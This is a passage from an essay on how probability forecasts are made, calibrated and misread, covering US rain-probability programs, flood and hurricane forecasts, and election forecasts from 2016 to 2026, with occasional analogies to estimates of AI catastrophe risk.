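| 60% | 61% | 52% |
| 70% | 69% | 70% |

The middle column shows very good calibration for forecasters with no computer guidance. They did worse when they were nearly sure, as it rained only 83% of the times they said 90%. The right-hand column is rougher, partly because the forecasters seldom gave high chances so far ahead. They said 50% only 16 times and 70% only 10 times.

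Stallard also measured skill, by calculating how much better the forecasts scored than the climate average would have:

Skill = 100 × (1 − B/C)

Here B is the forecaster's Brier score and C is the score for forecasting the average chance of rain every time. The skill was 41% for forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, 33% for 24 to 36 hours, and only 5% for 36 to 48 hours.

This collapse came mostly from a failure to separate wet periods from dry ones. Stallard broke the skill figure down into penalties, and at the longest range that failure carried a penalty of 91 points out of 100, compared with 4 for poor calibration. The forecasters' probabilities for the second day were still fairly well calibrated, but they were hardly more useful than a table of averages.

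Stallard therefore suggested that the Bureau publish coarser numbers for later periods. He found that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster couldn't tell a 50% chance from a 60% one, so he proposed publishing probabilities in steps of 20 points, starting at 20%. This is a sensible way to avoid implying more precision than forecasters have.

### What forecasters did in the 1965 program

In June 1965, George Cressman, the Weather Bureau's director of national meteorological services, wrote to his regional directors about forecast errors. He admitted that nobody knew how much error the public would accept. While researchers worked on better forecasts, he wanted the Bureau to tell people how uncertain the existing ones were, and he thought "the language of probability" was the most practical way to do it. He added that the public and some of the forecasters would need teaching first.

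Histories usually date the national program to 1965, but forecasters in the western states spent the following winter practicing in private. Diemer's *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (1966) reprints their instructions, each marked "not for public release". The main test ran from October to March at six regional centers and 26 local stations.

A forecaster at a regional center first estimated the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at each local station's official rain gauge. He did this for five periods covering the next three days and sent the estimates to the local forecasters as guidance. Each local forecaster studied these and whatever else he had, then chose his own probability for each period. He could pick from only thirteen values: 0, 2%, 5%, each multiple of ten from 10% to 90%, and 100%. Next to each choice he wrote the climate average.

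When the period ended, he checked the gauge and worked out Brier scores for the center's forecast, his own and the climate average. He mailed the sheets weekly to regional headquarters in Salt Lake City, which sent back his results monthly.

Another sixteen stations joined from January and drew their own calibration graphs. Their instructions included a worked example of a forecaster who says 80% forty times and sees rain on 24 of them, or 60%. He is forecasting too much rain and should lower his high numbers. The regional office had noticed that forecasters often made this mistake. It also warned those in dry places that a low number could still be a strong forecast, since 20% is five times the average where it rains in only 4% of periods.

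Over the first 36 hours, the local stations' forecasts beat the climate average by 21% and the centers' guidance beat it by 14%. From 36 to 72 hours, those margins fell to 6% and 3%. Each figure averages the stations' percentages, so a dry station with little to forecast counts as much as a wet one. The averages also hide some failures, such as the guidance that Los Angeles sent to Las Vegas, which beat the climate average in only one month out of six, and then by 3%.

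Of the sixteen stations that drew their own graphs, nine became well calibrated within three months, five needed more training, and two sent in too little data. Diemer reports that most stations got better with practice. This is plausible, but the test had no comparable group of forecasters who went without feedback, and some months are easier to forecast than others. One Arizona station also received new weather charts by fax during the test, which could explain a change in its scores.

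National records soon showed the same pattern as Philadelphia's. Glahn reports that in 1967–68 the Bureau's published probabilities were quite reliable except at the high end, where forecasters were still too confident of rain. By 1980–81 the probabilities were well calibrated across the full range.

In 1966 the meteorologist Edward Epstein estimated how far to trust the new probability forecasts before any results came in, as Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. He gave them about as much trust as he would give a record of ten past cases. When a forecaster said 50%, Epstein thought the right number could easily be anything from 20% to 80%. Ten more forecasts of 50%, five of them followed by rain, would have cut the standard deviation of his estimate from 15 percentage points to 11. By 1980 the national record was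 growing by around 12,000 forecasts every half year, so doubts like Epstein's no longer mattered much.

### Guidance from statistical models

Human forecasters produced the guidance in the 1965 tests. Computer models of the atmosphere already existed, but each run gave a single answer. Dallavalle explains in *The Early Years* that a run might predict rain without indicating how much confidence the forecaster should place in that prediction.

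Bob Glahn and his colleagues at the Bureau solved this with a method they called Model Output Statistics. They saved the model's past predictions for a place, matched them with the weather that followed, and used regression to estimate how often rain had come after predictions like today's. Because the regression was fitted to the model's past mistakes, it could correct for them. When it produced a chance below 0% or above 100%, the meteorologists rounded it to 0% or 100%. Forecasters in the eastern states received the method's first rain probabilities in 1969. On January 1, 1972, an automated version for the whole mainland replaced the guidance forecasters at the national center had written by hand.

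In an earlier experiment, Glahn tried to predict the height of the clouds at Washington National Airport five hours ahead. His statistical method gave a probability for each of several height categories, and he forecast the most likely one. He never forecast the lowest category, which is the dangerous one for pilots, because very low cloud was so rare that its probability was never the highest, even on days when that probability was far above normal. A forecaster who reports only the most likely outcome will almost never warn of a rare disaster, however good the probabilities are. That is a strong reason to publish the probability when an event is rare and serious, as an AI catastrophe would be.

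### Forecasters who disagreed about the number

In May and June 1972, seven years into the national program, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler sent a questionnaire to the people making these forecasts, and 689 of them (68%) replied. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports their answers to the question of what a rain probability should mean.

| Preferred meaning | Share of forecasters |
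|---|---|
| Chance of rain at a given point (the official definition) | 40.1% |
| Chance of rain somewhere in the area | 35.6% |
| Share of the area that will get rain | 14.5% |
| Something else | 9.8% |

Some forecasters said they used other definitions when preparing forecasts, not just that they preferred them. So some professionals, like some of the pedestrians, misread a 30% chance of rain.

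The choice of definition can change the number a great deal. Epstein worked out by how much in a simple model, in which round patches of rain fall at random across a region. If P is the chance of rain at a point, A is the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, and Q is the size of one patch divided by the size of the area, then:

1 − A = (1 − P)^k, where k = (1 + 1/√Q)²

When the chance of rain at any one point is 30%, the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area depends on the size of the rain patches. If each patch is a hundred times as large as the area, as in a big winter storm, that chance is 35%, and confusing the two does little harm. If each patch is only as large as the area, the chance rises to 76%.

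Winkler and Murphy then tested whether forecasters could handle both questions. From November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters in St. Louis gave the chance of rain at five particular gauges, the average chance across the city, and the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges. Their forecasts of the average chance, the kind of number they published every day, came within 0.2 percentage points of how often it rained. They put the chance of rain somewhere in the area at 24% on average, but it rained 33% of the time. In 59 of the 771 sets of forecasts, they gave the whole area a lower chance of rain than one of the points inside it, though the area's chance can't be lower.

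The same people, on the same days, were very well calibrated on one question and poorly calibrated on a closely related one. The most likely explanation is practice, since they had years of experience with point forecasts and little with the other kind. This was only one city in one winter, when rain usually fell on every gauge or none, and a summer of scattered showers might have been even harder to forecast. But the result should make us cautious about assuming that someone who forecasts AI test scores well will also be well calibrated on AI catastrophes.

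The questionnaire also raised doubts about whether forecasters reported the chances they believed. In Murphy and Winkler's *Probability Forecasts* (1974), about half the forecasters said that their impressions of how the public read the numbers affected their forecasts. Some pushed their forecasts toward 0 or 100% as a result, and others pushed them toward the climate average. The Brier score discourages this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the chance she believes, but it couldn't remove the temptation to adjust forecasts for the public. Murphy and Winkler recommended a training manual for forecasters and a free brochure for the public.

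Not everyone had welcomed the program. Ayer's *Probability Forecasting*, a Weather Bureau memorandum about fire weather in Oregon, mentions "some apparent disenchantment" among the public. Murphy and Winkler's *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973) describes early resistance from the public and from forecasters, but says that both had come to regard the probabilities as an important part of the forecast. But people can like a forecast without understanding it, and Wilks finds confusion about the meaning of rain probabilities in research from the 1960s and again in work from 2014, even among statistically literate people.

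### Extra rain on television

Many Americans get their forecasts from broadcasters and private companies, which are free to change the official numbers. In 2008 the engineers Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim published a study of more than 50,000 rain forecasts by The Weather Channel. They found the forecasts fairly well calibrated up to about three days ahead and less so after that. The channel often overstated low chances of rain. Nate Silver, in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, wrote that when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He also described an amateur's check of local television forecasts in Kansas City, where it stayed dry on about a third of the days given a 100% chance of rain.

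Broadcasters are usually said to inflate low chances of rain because viewers get angry about a ruined picnic and don't mind an unexpected sunny day. A broadcaster who turns 5% into 20% avoids complaints and may even help people who forget their umbrellas, but he also makes their decision for them. Wilks argues that a probability lets the forecaster say how likely rain is and leaves each user to decide whether that is likely enough to act on. A roofer who would lose a day's pay by staying home needs to know that the chance is 5%. Anyone who raises an AI risk estimate as a precaution makes the same mistake, because readers may add a precaution of their own.

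The National Weather Service (called the Weather Bureau until 1970) cannot control what broadcasters say. The best it can do is publish its own probabilities where anyone can find them, and it now does this online.

### A flood forecast and a hurricane map

In 1997 the Weather Service gave two figures for the Red River at Grand Forks, the higher of which was 49 feet. Many residents took that as a ceiling, but the river crested at just over 54 feet. The National Research Council describes the figures as an expected level and a lower one, so neither indicated how much higher the water could go. The forecasts stayed several feet too low until a few days before the crest, and by then the city had built its defenses around the earlier outlook.

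Many people blamed the Weather Service. About two weeks after the flood, the city engineer said that with proper notice "we could have protected the city to almost any elevation". He was imagining that the city had known the final crest in advance, but nobody could have told him that. It is fairer to ask what Grand Forks would have done if the Weather Service had said the river had, say, a 10% chance of reaching 54 feet. The city might have decided against paying for higher levees, but it would at least have known that it was taking a risk.

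The Weather Service later introduced river forecasts that give the chance of the water reaching each of several heights. Some of its offices now also publish low and high snowfall figures along with the expected amount, and say there is a 1-in-10 chance of more snow than the high figure.

The National Hurricane Center's forecast cone shows that a picture of uncertainty can also mislead. The cone is the widening white shape on maps of an approaching storm. The agency draws it by putting a circle around each predicted position of the storm's center, large enough to have contained two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years. The cone therefore covers only where the storm's center will probably go, and the center should fall outside the circle about a third of the time. The agency also uses the same set of circles for every storm in a season, however hard the storm is to predict.

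People often read the cone as the area the hurricane will damage and assume they are safe outside it. Others look only at the line down the middle. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley ran toward Tampa, but the storm turned and came ashore about a hundred miles south, near Punta Gorda. Punta Gorda was inside the cone and under a hurricane warning, but many people there had expected Charley to hit Tampa.

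The Center kept the cone and added other maps. One shows the chance of tropical-storm-force winds at each place over the next five days, which is much closer to what a resident wants to know. The National Research Council printed an experimental version of this map in 2006. The Center also offers a cone without the line, and in 2024 it began testing one that marks warnings for inland areas.

The National Research Council found an ambiguity in the government's seasonal forecast maps, which give the chance that a season will be warmer or colder than normal. The maps label some areas "equal chances". Usually this means that the forecasters have no skill there, but it can also mean that they have looked at the evidence and think above, near and below normal are equally likely. Someone planning for the season can't tell which. Listeners likewise can't tell whether an AI researcher who answers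 "50-50" has no basis for an estimate or has weighed the evidence and thinks the odds are even.

### Ensembles and warnings

Forecasters now get most of their probabilities from ensembles, which are sets of runs of the same weather model. Each run starts from slightly different conditions because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. If it rains in 15 runs out of 50, a first estimate of the chance of rain is 30%. Wilks credits the method to a 1969 paper by Epstein. The American and European forecasting centers began running ensembles routinely in December 1992, and in December 2025 the US government added an ensemble that uses an AI model trained on past weather.

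FiveThirtyEight got Clinton's 71% in much the same way, by counting wins in simulated elections. Weather forecasters have learned not to publish such counts uncorrected. Glahn explains that the runs in an ensemble tend to resemble one another too closely, which makes its probabilities too extreme, so meteorologists have to correct them using the results of past forecasts. Election forecasters have few past results to use for such corrections, and people who simulate the path to an AI catastrophe have none.

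Probabilities were slow to spread beyond rain forecasts. The National Research Council complained in 2006 that the Weather Service still gave most of its seven-day forecast as single values, a practice it called scientifically invalid. The Weather Service had produced probabilities for cloud height and visibility decades earlier, but dropped most of them because its own forecasters didn't use them. Lack of ability wasn't the reason, since Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, had found that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for temperature too. Glahn thinks the public never demanded probabilities, and that many meteorologists doubted the public would understand them. Describing the whole range of possible temperatures also takes about ten times as many numbers as giving one, which was a practical obstacle.

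For the most urgent dangers, the Weather Service has focused on severity rather than probability. The National Research Council described the dilemma: people act on clear, consistent instructions, and a percentage in a tornado warning might delay them, but they have also seen false alarms and will guess the odds themselves. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the Weather Service began adding labels such as "considerable" and "catastrophic" to its warnings to describe the damage it expected, without giving a figure for how likely the event was.

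The floods in central Texas in July 2025 tested both kinds of message. On the afternoon of July 3, the Weather Service issued a flood watch that mentioned 5 to 7 inches of rain in isolated spots. At 1:14 the next morning, it issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County with the "considerable" label. Some places got far more rain than the watch had mentioned, the Guadalupe River rose more than 20 feet in under two hours, and more than 130 people died across the region. The state's emergency management chief said none of the forecasts had predicted so much rain at that location. Many meteorologists replied that the warning had come hours before the worst of the flooding.

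Both sides had a point. The 7-inch rainfall forecast had the same weakness as the 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks, because neither included the chance of a higher figure. But better wording alone would not have saved people who never received the warning. Many of them were asleep, and Kerr County had no flood sirens along the river.

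## What the press, campaigns and officials did with election forecasts

The National Weather Service issues an official chance of rain, but nobody issues an official chance that a candidate will become president, so voters in 2016 could choose among at least five prominent forecasts. All five favored Clinton. FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71% chance of winning, The New York Times 85%, Reuters 90% and HuffPost 98%. The fifth came from Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium. On election day, Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) put his figure at over 99%, though Wang later said it was 93%.

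### Why the forecasts disagreed

The forecasters largely agreed about who was ahead and by how much. That December, Wang wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) website that everyone who combined the polls had found a similar lead for Clinton. The forecasters disagreed about how wrong the polls might be, and especially about whether polls in different states would all miss in the same direction.

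Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance in each of three states and must win all three. If the polling errors in those states are independent, her chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the errors always move together, she wins all three whenever she wins one, and her chance is 20%.

Reuters left shared errors out of its forecast, according to Quartz, while FiveThirtyEight included them and warned readers about them before the election. Wang included them too, but assumed they would be smaller than 1 percentage point on election day. He estimated that FiveThirtyEight had allowed for about 4 points.

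Wang set that assumption in one line of his script and had considered it minor. He explained its effect in an email that he later posted on the Princeton Election Consortium site. His model put Clinton 1.1 points above the level at which the race would be tied. Under a normal curve, that lead gives a 93% chance of winning if the typical error is 0.75 points, but about 71% if it is 2 points. Wang calculated that his model would have given Clinton 68% if he had set the shared error at 2 points, which was about the size of the polls' actual error.

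Two of the most confident forecasts also grew more confident as the election approached. Natalie Jackson, who built HuffPost's model, explained in a 2020 article for the Center for Politics that she had tied its uncertainty mainly to the number of days left, because polls taken closer to an election are usually more accurate. As that number fell, her forecast of Clinton's chances rose from 84% at the start of October to 98%, even though some polls showed the race tightening. Wang had started with a shared error of 3 points and also let it shrink over time. FiveThirtyEight's figure for Clinton fell over the last two weeks of the campaign.

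Late polls are better than early ones, but they can still err in the same direction. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023), the polling profession's official review, found two main reasons why state polls had underestimated Trump. First, college graduates were more likely to answer surveys and to back Clinton, and many state pollsters didn't correct for this. Second, many voters decided late. In Wisconsin, about 13% of voters made up their minds in the final week, and they favored Trump by nearly 30 points. Compared with an even split, that added almost 4 points to his margin in the state, and a poll taken ten days before the election could not have caught it.

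The national polls did well. They had Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, and she won the popular vote by 2.1. Even the state polls showed a close race. The final averages from the website RealClearPolitics gave Clinton 272 electoral votes to Trump's 266. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

### What reached the public

People could see these numbers without visiting a forecasting site. Westwood and colleagues counted more than 9,800 articles that mentioned probability forecasts between August 1 and November 7, 2016. Cable news mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day. Twitter users posted 281,661 links to the major forecasts, about ten times as many as to the major collections of polls. Every forecasting site in the analysis had mostly liberal readers, and the one poll-averaging site with a conservative readership,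 RealClearPolitics, didn't publish probabilities.

These counts measure how widely the forecasts spread, but not what people concluded from them. People also had other reasons to expect a Clinton victory. Kennedy and colleagues list two that the press covered heavily: early voting that seemed to favor her in Florida and North Carolina, and polls showing her ahead in three midwestern and northern states that Democrats had won six times in a row.

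Silver argues that the press was more confident than the evidence allowed. He told the Harvard Gazette that political reporters, who mostly work in a few liberal cities, read all the mixed evidence as good news for Clinton. Many remembered that Barack Obama had held a similar lead in 2012 and won. But Clinton's lead was much less secure because more voters were undecided or backing someone else. She led by about 46% to 43%, which left 11% of voters, while Obama had led by about 49% to 46%, which left 5%.

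Silver called all fifty states correctly in 2012, and Brooke Gladstone, a host of the radio program On the Media, suggested to him that his success had encouraged journalists to put too much faith in poll numbers.

Silver also said the public had been less sure than the media that Clinton would win. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, partly supports him. Westwood and colleagues report that just over 30% of Democrats in the 2016 survey expected Clinton to win comfortably. That was the highest figure in either party since 2000, but most Democrats still did not expect a comfortable win.

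After the election, many commentators did not distinguish a forecast of 71% from one of 99%. On election night, the CNN anchor Jake Tapper said that a Trump win would put the polling industry "out of business", and the "voter projection industry" with it. The New Republic compared the failure to that of the Literary Digest, a magazine whose 1936 poll wrongly pointed to a defeat for Franklin Roosevelt, who won by 24 points. That comparison was unfair to the national pollsters of 2016, who missed by about one point. Current Affairs' *Why You Should Never, Ever Listen To Nate Silver* (2016) dismissed Silver's defense that he had given Trump a better chance than rival forecasters had, because he had still made Clinton the favorite. This is outcome bias, but the magazine had a stronger case about the Republican primaries, in which Silver had repeatedly written Trump off. Silver concedes that mistake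 and says that he had no model for the primaries and had been "winging it".

### Whether the forecasts kept people home

Clinton suspected that the forecasts had cost her votes. Westwood and colleagues quote her complaint that nobody could calculate how many people kept hearing figures like 88% and so "thought it was in the bag".

The best survey evidence comes from a question in the same academic survey about how close people expect the upcoming presidential race to be. People who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. In data from 1952 to 2016, Westwood and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for each person's party and past voting, the year, and how close the election turned out to be.

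This doesn't prove that forecasts reduce turnout. Respondents reported what they expected, not why, and most of the elections covered took place before news organizations published win probabilities. Something else could also explain why people who expect a lopsided race vote less. People who pay little attention to politics may be more likely to assume a race is lopsided and less likely to vote. People who have already decided to stay home may like to think the result is settled. Adjusting for past voting removes some of this problem, but habitual voters who have lost interest in a particular year would still distort the comparison.

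The evidence is stronger that people vote less when they know who has won. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. But a forecast made weeks before an election leaves much more doubt about the result than an exit poll does.

If the entire 2.5% gap was cause and effect, and it applied only to the 30% of Democrats who expected a comfortable win in 2016, then by a rough calculation Clinton lost a little under 1% of her votes, or about 0.4 points of the total vote. Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. An effect of that size could have lost her Michigan, but winning Michigan alone would not have made her president.

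Westwood and colleagues think the effect could have been larger, and their main evidence is an experiment in which people played a voting game. Kennedy and colleagues conclude only that the forecasts helped convince people that Clinton was sure to win, "with unknown consequences for turnout". The survey data don't support a stronger conclusion.

### Officials who expected a Clinton presidency

On October 28, 2016, eleven days before the election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that the bureau would examine more emails in its investigation of Clinton. He later told ABC News that he had been "operating in a world where Hillary Clinton was gonna beat Donald Trump", and that this must have influenced him (Keneally, 2018, *Comey says everyone*). He had feared that if he kept the emails secret, Clinton would look illegitimate as soon as they came out after her victory.

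That argument covers only what would happen if Clinton won. FiveThirtyEight was giving Trump a real chance at the time, and in a race that close, the letter might affect who won. An official who took that chance seriously would have had to weigh the risk of tipping the election against the risk of embarrassing the next president.

Comey's account has limits as evidence. He gave it a year and a half later, while promoting a book, and said that he didn't remember consciously thinking about who would win. He also said that even if the letter had made Clinton lose, it wouldn't change how he thought about the decision. He blamed the polls rather than a forecast, and recalled them showing that Trump had "no chance", although they had shown a close race.

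President Obama seems to have made the same assumption. When officials discussed whether to tell the public about Russian interference in the election, Comey heard him say that "Putin backed the wrong horse". Comey took this to mean that the Russian effort would fail anyway, and that announcing it would only help Russia undermine trust in the result.

The assumption that Clinton would win "contributed to the lack of urgency" in the Obama administration's response to Russian election interference, according to a June 2017 Washington Post investigation quoted in Salon's *Here's how Obama reacted to Russia's attempts to influence the 2016 election* (2017). The Post's report, republished in The Press Democrat as *Obama's secret struggle to punish Russia for Vladimir Putin's election assault*, says the CIA told Obama in early August 2016 that Vladimir Putin was directing a campaign to damage Clinton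 and help Trump. Officials debated dozens of possible responses over five months. In late December, Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats, closed two compounds and imposed narrow sanctions that even some of their designers called largely symbolic.

The same reporting gives other reasons for the delay. According to The Hindu's summary, Obama worried that people would accuse him of manipulating the election. A senior official told the Post that the administration had "ample time after the election, regardless of outcome" to punish Russia. Obama's defenders believe his warnings stopped Moscow from doing worse, such as sabotaging voting systems. So confidence that Clinton would win was probably one of several causes, and nobody in these accounts mentions reading a particular forecast.

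In both cases, experienced officials planned for the most likely outcome as if it were certain. Lawmakers who treat a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe as zero would make the same mistake.

### Misread forecasts and overconfident ones

The forecasters disagreed about what had gone wrong. Silver mostly blamed the press. He told the Harvard Gazette that he sympathized with ordinary readers who struggled with a figure like 30%, but had "no sympathy for journalists who don't get probability". He accused The New York Times of treating Clinton's victory as certain in its reporting and then blaming the data when she lost.

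Jackson blamed forecasts like her own. She had refused to add sources of error that she considered subjective, and she concluded that a forecaster who uses only data will underestimate the uncertainty. Pollsters can't fully measure how wrong they might be, partly because they are sampling the voters in an election that hasn't happened yet. The models that try to account for this are too complicated for most readers, who see only a simple percentage. Jackson doesn't object to analysts working on the problem, but she thinks marketing the results to the public is "at best a disservice" and could, at worst, change who wins.

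Silver and Jackson were describing different failures, and both occurred in 2016. Readers who took FiveThirtyEight's 71% to mean that Clinton was certain to win had misread the forecast, and a better error estimate would not have helped them. Readers who drew the same conclusion from HuffPost's 98% had read it more or less correctly, but the forecast was overconfident, so teaching them about probability would not have helped.

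Past polling errors, as well as Trump's win, are evidence that some forecasts were overconfident, and anyone could have checked the forecasts' assumptions against those errors before the election. Nautilus points out that polls on Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union had missed by about 4 points only months earlier. Wang's final allowance of less than 1 point for polling error looks much too small by comparison.

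Nautilus also criticizes Silver's 71.4%, because a small change in the assumed error can change the probability a lot. This is a fair objection to the decimal point but a less convincing reason to withhold the number, since a reader who knows only that Clinton leads by 3 points still has to guess how likely she is to win. Silver says that people are bad at this and that a model is supposed to do it for them. Comey's account supports Silver, because Comey says he was going by the polls, and he took a narrow lead to mean "no chance" without relying on a forecaster.

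As a compromise, Wang proposed to stop emphasizing probabilities and say instead that a candidate leads by "two percentage points, plus or minus two percentage points". He largely followed through. In 2024 his site's headline forecast listed a range of 239 to 292 electoral votes for Kamala Harris and how far the race was from a toss-up. Harris won 226, so the result fell outside his range even though the headline left out the probability.

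### From 2018 to 2024

FiveThirtyEight kept its probabilities but changed how it presented them. For the 2018 midterms, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, it led with odds, so an 84.7% chance of a Democratic House became "6 in 7". Silver thought odds made the uncertainty easier to explain. But that October he told a columnist that the media's understanding of probability was "very poor" (The Day, *Nate Silver’s warning about midterm predictions that journalists won't want to hear*).

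An error in FiveThirtyEight's live House forecast on election night in 2018 suggested that people with money at stake were still following forecasts. Early vote counts skewed the forecast, and at about 8:15 p.m. it gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House, which they went on to lose. Westwood and colleagues found that during this period the odds of a Republican win also rose above 50% on PredictIt, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a rough probability. Yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), apparently because traders expected more inflation under a Republican House. FiveThirtyEight then changed the model to wait for projected winners.

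The timing suggests that the forecast moved the markets. It was one in the morning in London, which had the only bond market open at that hour, and little else was happening in the United States. But traders could see the same partial vote counts that had skewed the forecast, and some may have made the same mistake independently. One episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In 2020, FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning, and he won. Scher, a political journalist, found in the Washington Monthly that the site had overestimated Biden's national margin by 3.5 points and picked the wrong winner in Florida and North Carolina. The national polls of 2016 had missed by only 1.1 points. The larger error in 2020 did less damage to the forecasters' reputation for picking winners because Biden's lead was large enough that he won anyway.

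Gelman and Morris, who built The Economist's forecast, also resisted taking much credit. In *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020), they checked how many states had landed inside their published ranges. The record looked fairly good, but they attributed that to luck. If Biden had done slightly better everywhere, all fifty states would have fallen inside their ranges, and if he had done slightly worse, many would have fallen outside.

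Democrats did much worse in the House races than expected. A week before the election, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said that she was already trying to win the 2022 election "two years in advance" by winning so heavily in 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Republicans won all 27 House races listed as ‘toss-ups’ — and then some* reported instead that her party was likely to lose about 15 seats. If those toss-ups had been 27 separate coin flips, Republicans would have won them all about once in 134 million tries, but the races were not independent. The analysts at the Cook Political Report (2020), who had rated the races, noted that their early estimate of the result, a Republican gain of five to ten seats, was about what they had expected at the start of the campaign, before they persuaded themselves otherwise.

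By September 2024, readers were again watching every small change in the forecasts. Scher describes "Silver-driven panic" among Democrats when Silver Bulletin put Trump's chance of winning above 60%. Most other forecasters put Harris's chance in the mid-50s. All these forecasts described a race that either candidate could easily win, though many readers thought they contradicted each other because they had different favorites. If the typical error in a candidate's margin is 4 points, a 61% chance for Trump and a 55% chance for Harris imply expected margins less than 2 points apart.

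Scher concludes that readers should give up probability forecasts and look at polling averages, with frequent reminders that polls can be wrong. In 2016, the simple averages at RealClearPolitics correctly gave Trump a slight edge in Florida and North Carolina, where FiveThirtyEight favored Clinton. But in 2012, FiveThirtyEight called every state correctly, while the averages missed Florida. This comparison covers too few elections to show that either method is better, but it does support Scher's narrower point that a complicated model may add little when the polls already show a very close race.

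### The 2026 midterms

Forecasters were far more confident about the House in 2026. On the morning of the election, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted Morris explaining that House polls had never missed by enough to save the Republicans. For the Senate, he said Democrats would have 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the last two midterms, but 50 seats, and probably no majority, if they missed as they had in recent presidential years. This was more useful than a bare percentage because readers could see how the polls would have to miss for Democrats to fall short.

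By then, news coverage routinely put prediction markets beside the forecasters' models. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, wrote on election day that both were nearly certain of a Democratic House and favored Democrats in the Senate. Fisher notes that both relied, directly or indirectly, on the same polls and historical record, so an error in the polls would probably have misled both. Readers should likewise be careful about treating similar risk estimates from several AI experts as confirmation, because the experts may all have started from the same assumptions.

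Fisher also expected people to judge the result against the forecasts. When a forecast is confident, this can make an ordinary victory look like a failure. He wrote that a Democratic House would be "an achievement but not a remarkable one", and that Democrats ought to be disappointed with fewer seats than the 233 to 235 they had won in 2006 and 2018. But because new district maps might have cost them about 12 seats, he suggested judging them by their share of the vote.

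Democrats won both chambers, as the forecasters had expected. But they also won more than a dozen House races in which none of ten forecasts had made the Democrat the favorite, according to *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) in TIME. Several of these winners had spent much less than their opponents, and many were new to politics.

This sounds worse for the forecasters than it is. Some of the ratings in those races were toss-ups, which don't predict a winner. Upsets are also normal when there are 435 seats. If a forecaster correctly gives the underdog a 20% chance in each of 50 races, about ten underdogs should win.

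The more worrying possibility is that the forecasters all underestimated Democrats, as they had underestimated Republicans in 2020. TIME's list can't show this because it includes only races that Democrats won. Testing it would also require counting the seats that Republicans won unexpectedly and checking the forecasters' calibration across all races.

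## Experiments on how people read forecast numbers

Nobody controlled which forecasts voters saw in 2016, so it is hard to tell how the numbers affected them. In an experiment, researchers can show the same forecast in different forms to randomly chosen groups and compare what each group concludes. Such experiments on election and weather forecasts have led researchers to nearly opposite conclusions. Westwood and colleagues call probabilities "inherently unintuitive" and doubt that even a massive public education effort would help much. Weather researchers mostly find that ordinary people make better decisions when a forecast includes probabilities.

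### One race, two numbers

Westwood and colleagues ran their first experiment on 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Participants read about an imaginary US Senate race. Candidate A was well qualified and shared most of the participant's views, while candidate B was less qualified and did not share most of those views. Some participants then saw A's expected vote share, some saw A's win probability, and some saw both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the matching win probabilities from 13% to 87%. Everyone then estimated A's vote share and A's chance of winning. The table shows the average answers to the most favorable forecast.

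| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the win probability expected a landslide. Across all the forecasts, they were also about 7% more certain of who would win than people who saw the vote share.

But both groups underestimated A's chance of winning. Those who had just read "87%" put it 17 points too low, and those who had read "55% of the vote" put it 27 points too low. Compared with the vote share, the win probability therefore gave people a worse idea of the margin but a better idea of A's chance of winning. People who worry that voters will take a result for granted can cite the first finding, while the second is useful to those who want readers to know how likely an upset is.

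Participants may also have had good reasons to discount the 87% forecast. Westwood and colleagues point out that most forecasters underestimate polling error, and that people could remember how confident the 2016 forecasts had been. Some who answered "70%" may have understood the forecast but not fully believed it.

The two formats were not exactly equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share without a win probability also saw a margin of error of 2 points. Taken literally, a forecast of 55% plus or minus 2 makes A almost certain to win. The researchers calculated that margin from the error in an average of 20 simulated polls, but calculated the 87% win probability from the much wider spread among the individual polls. The mismatch made little practical difference, because people gave the same answers with or without the margin of error. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to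 replace win probabilities with a vote share and a margin of error.

Some participants mistook the win probability for a vote share. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave an answer that close to the matching win probability, so coincidence explains very few of these matches. Among participants who saw both numbers, 2.1% gave a vote share within one point of the win probability.

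This mistake can't explain the whole landslide effect. Even if 8.6% of the people who saw "87% chance of winning" expected A to get 87% of the vote, the others must still have expected about 62.5% on average. A vaguer confusion between vote share and chance of winning seems to have been more common. Among all participants, 38% gave the same number for A's vote share and chance of winning, though nearly half of them answered 50% to both. Westwood and colleagues conclude that many people think about elections in terms of vote shares by default.

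### A game in which voting costs a dollar

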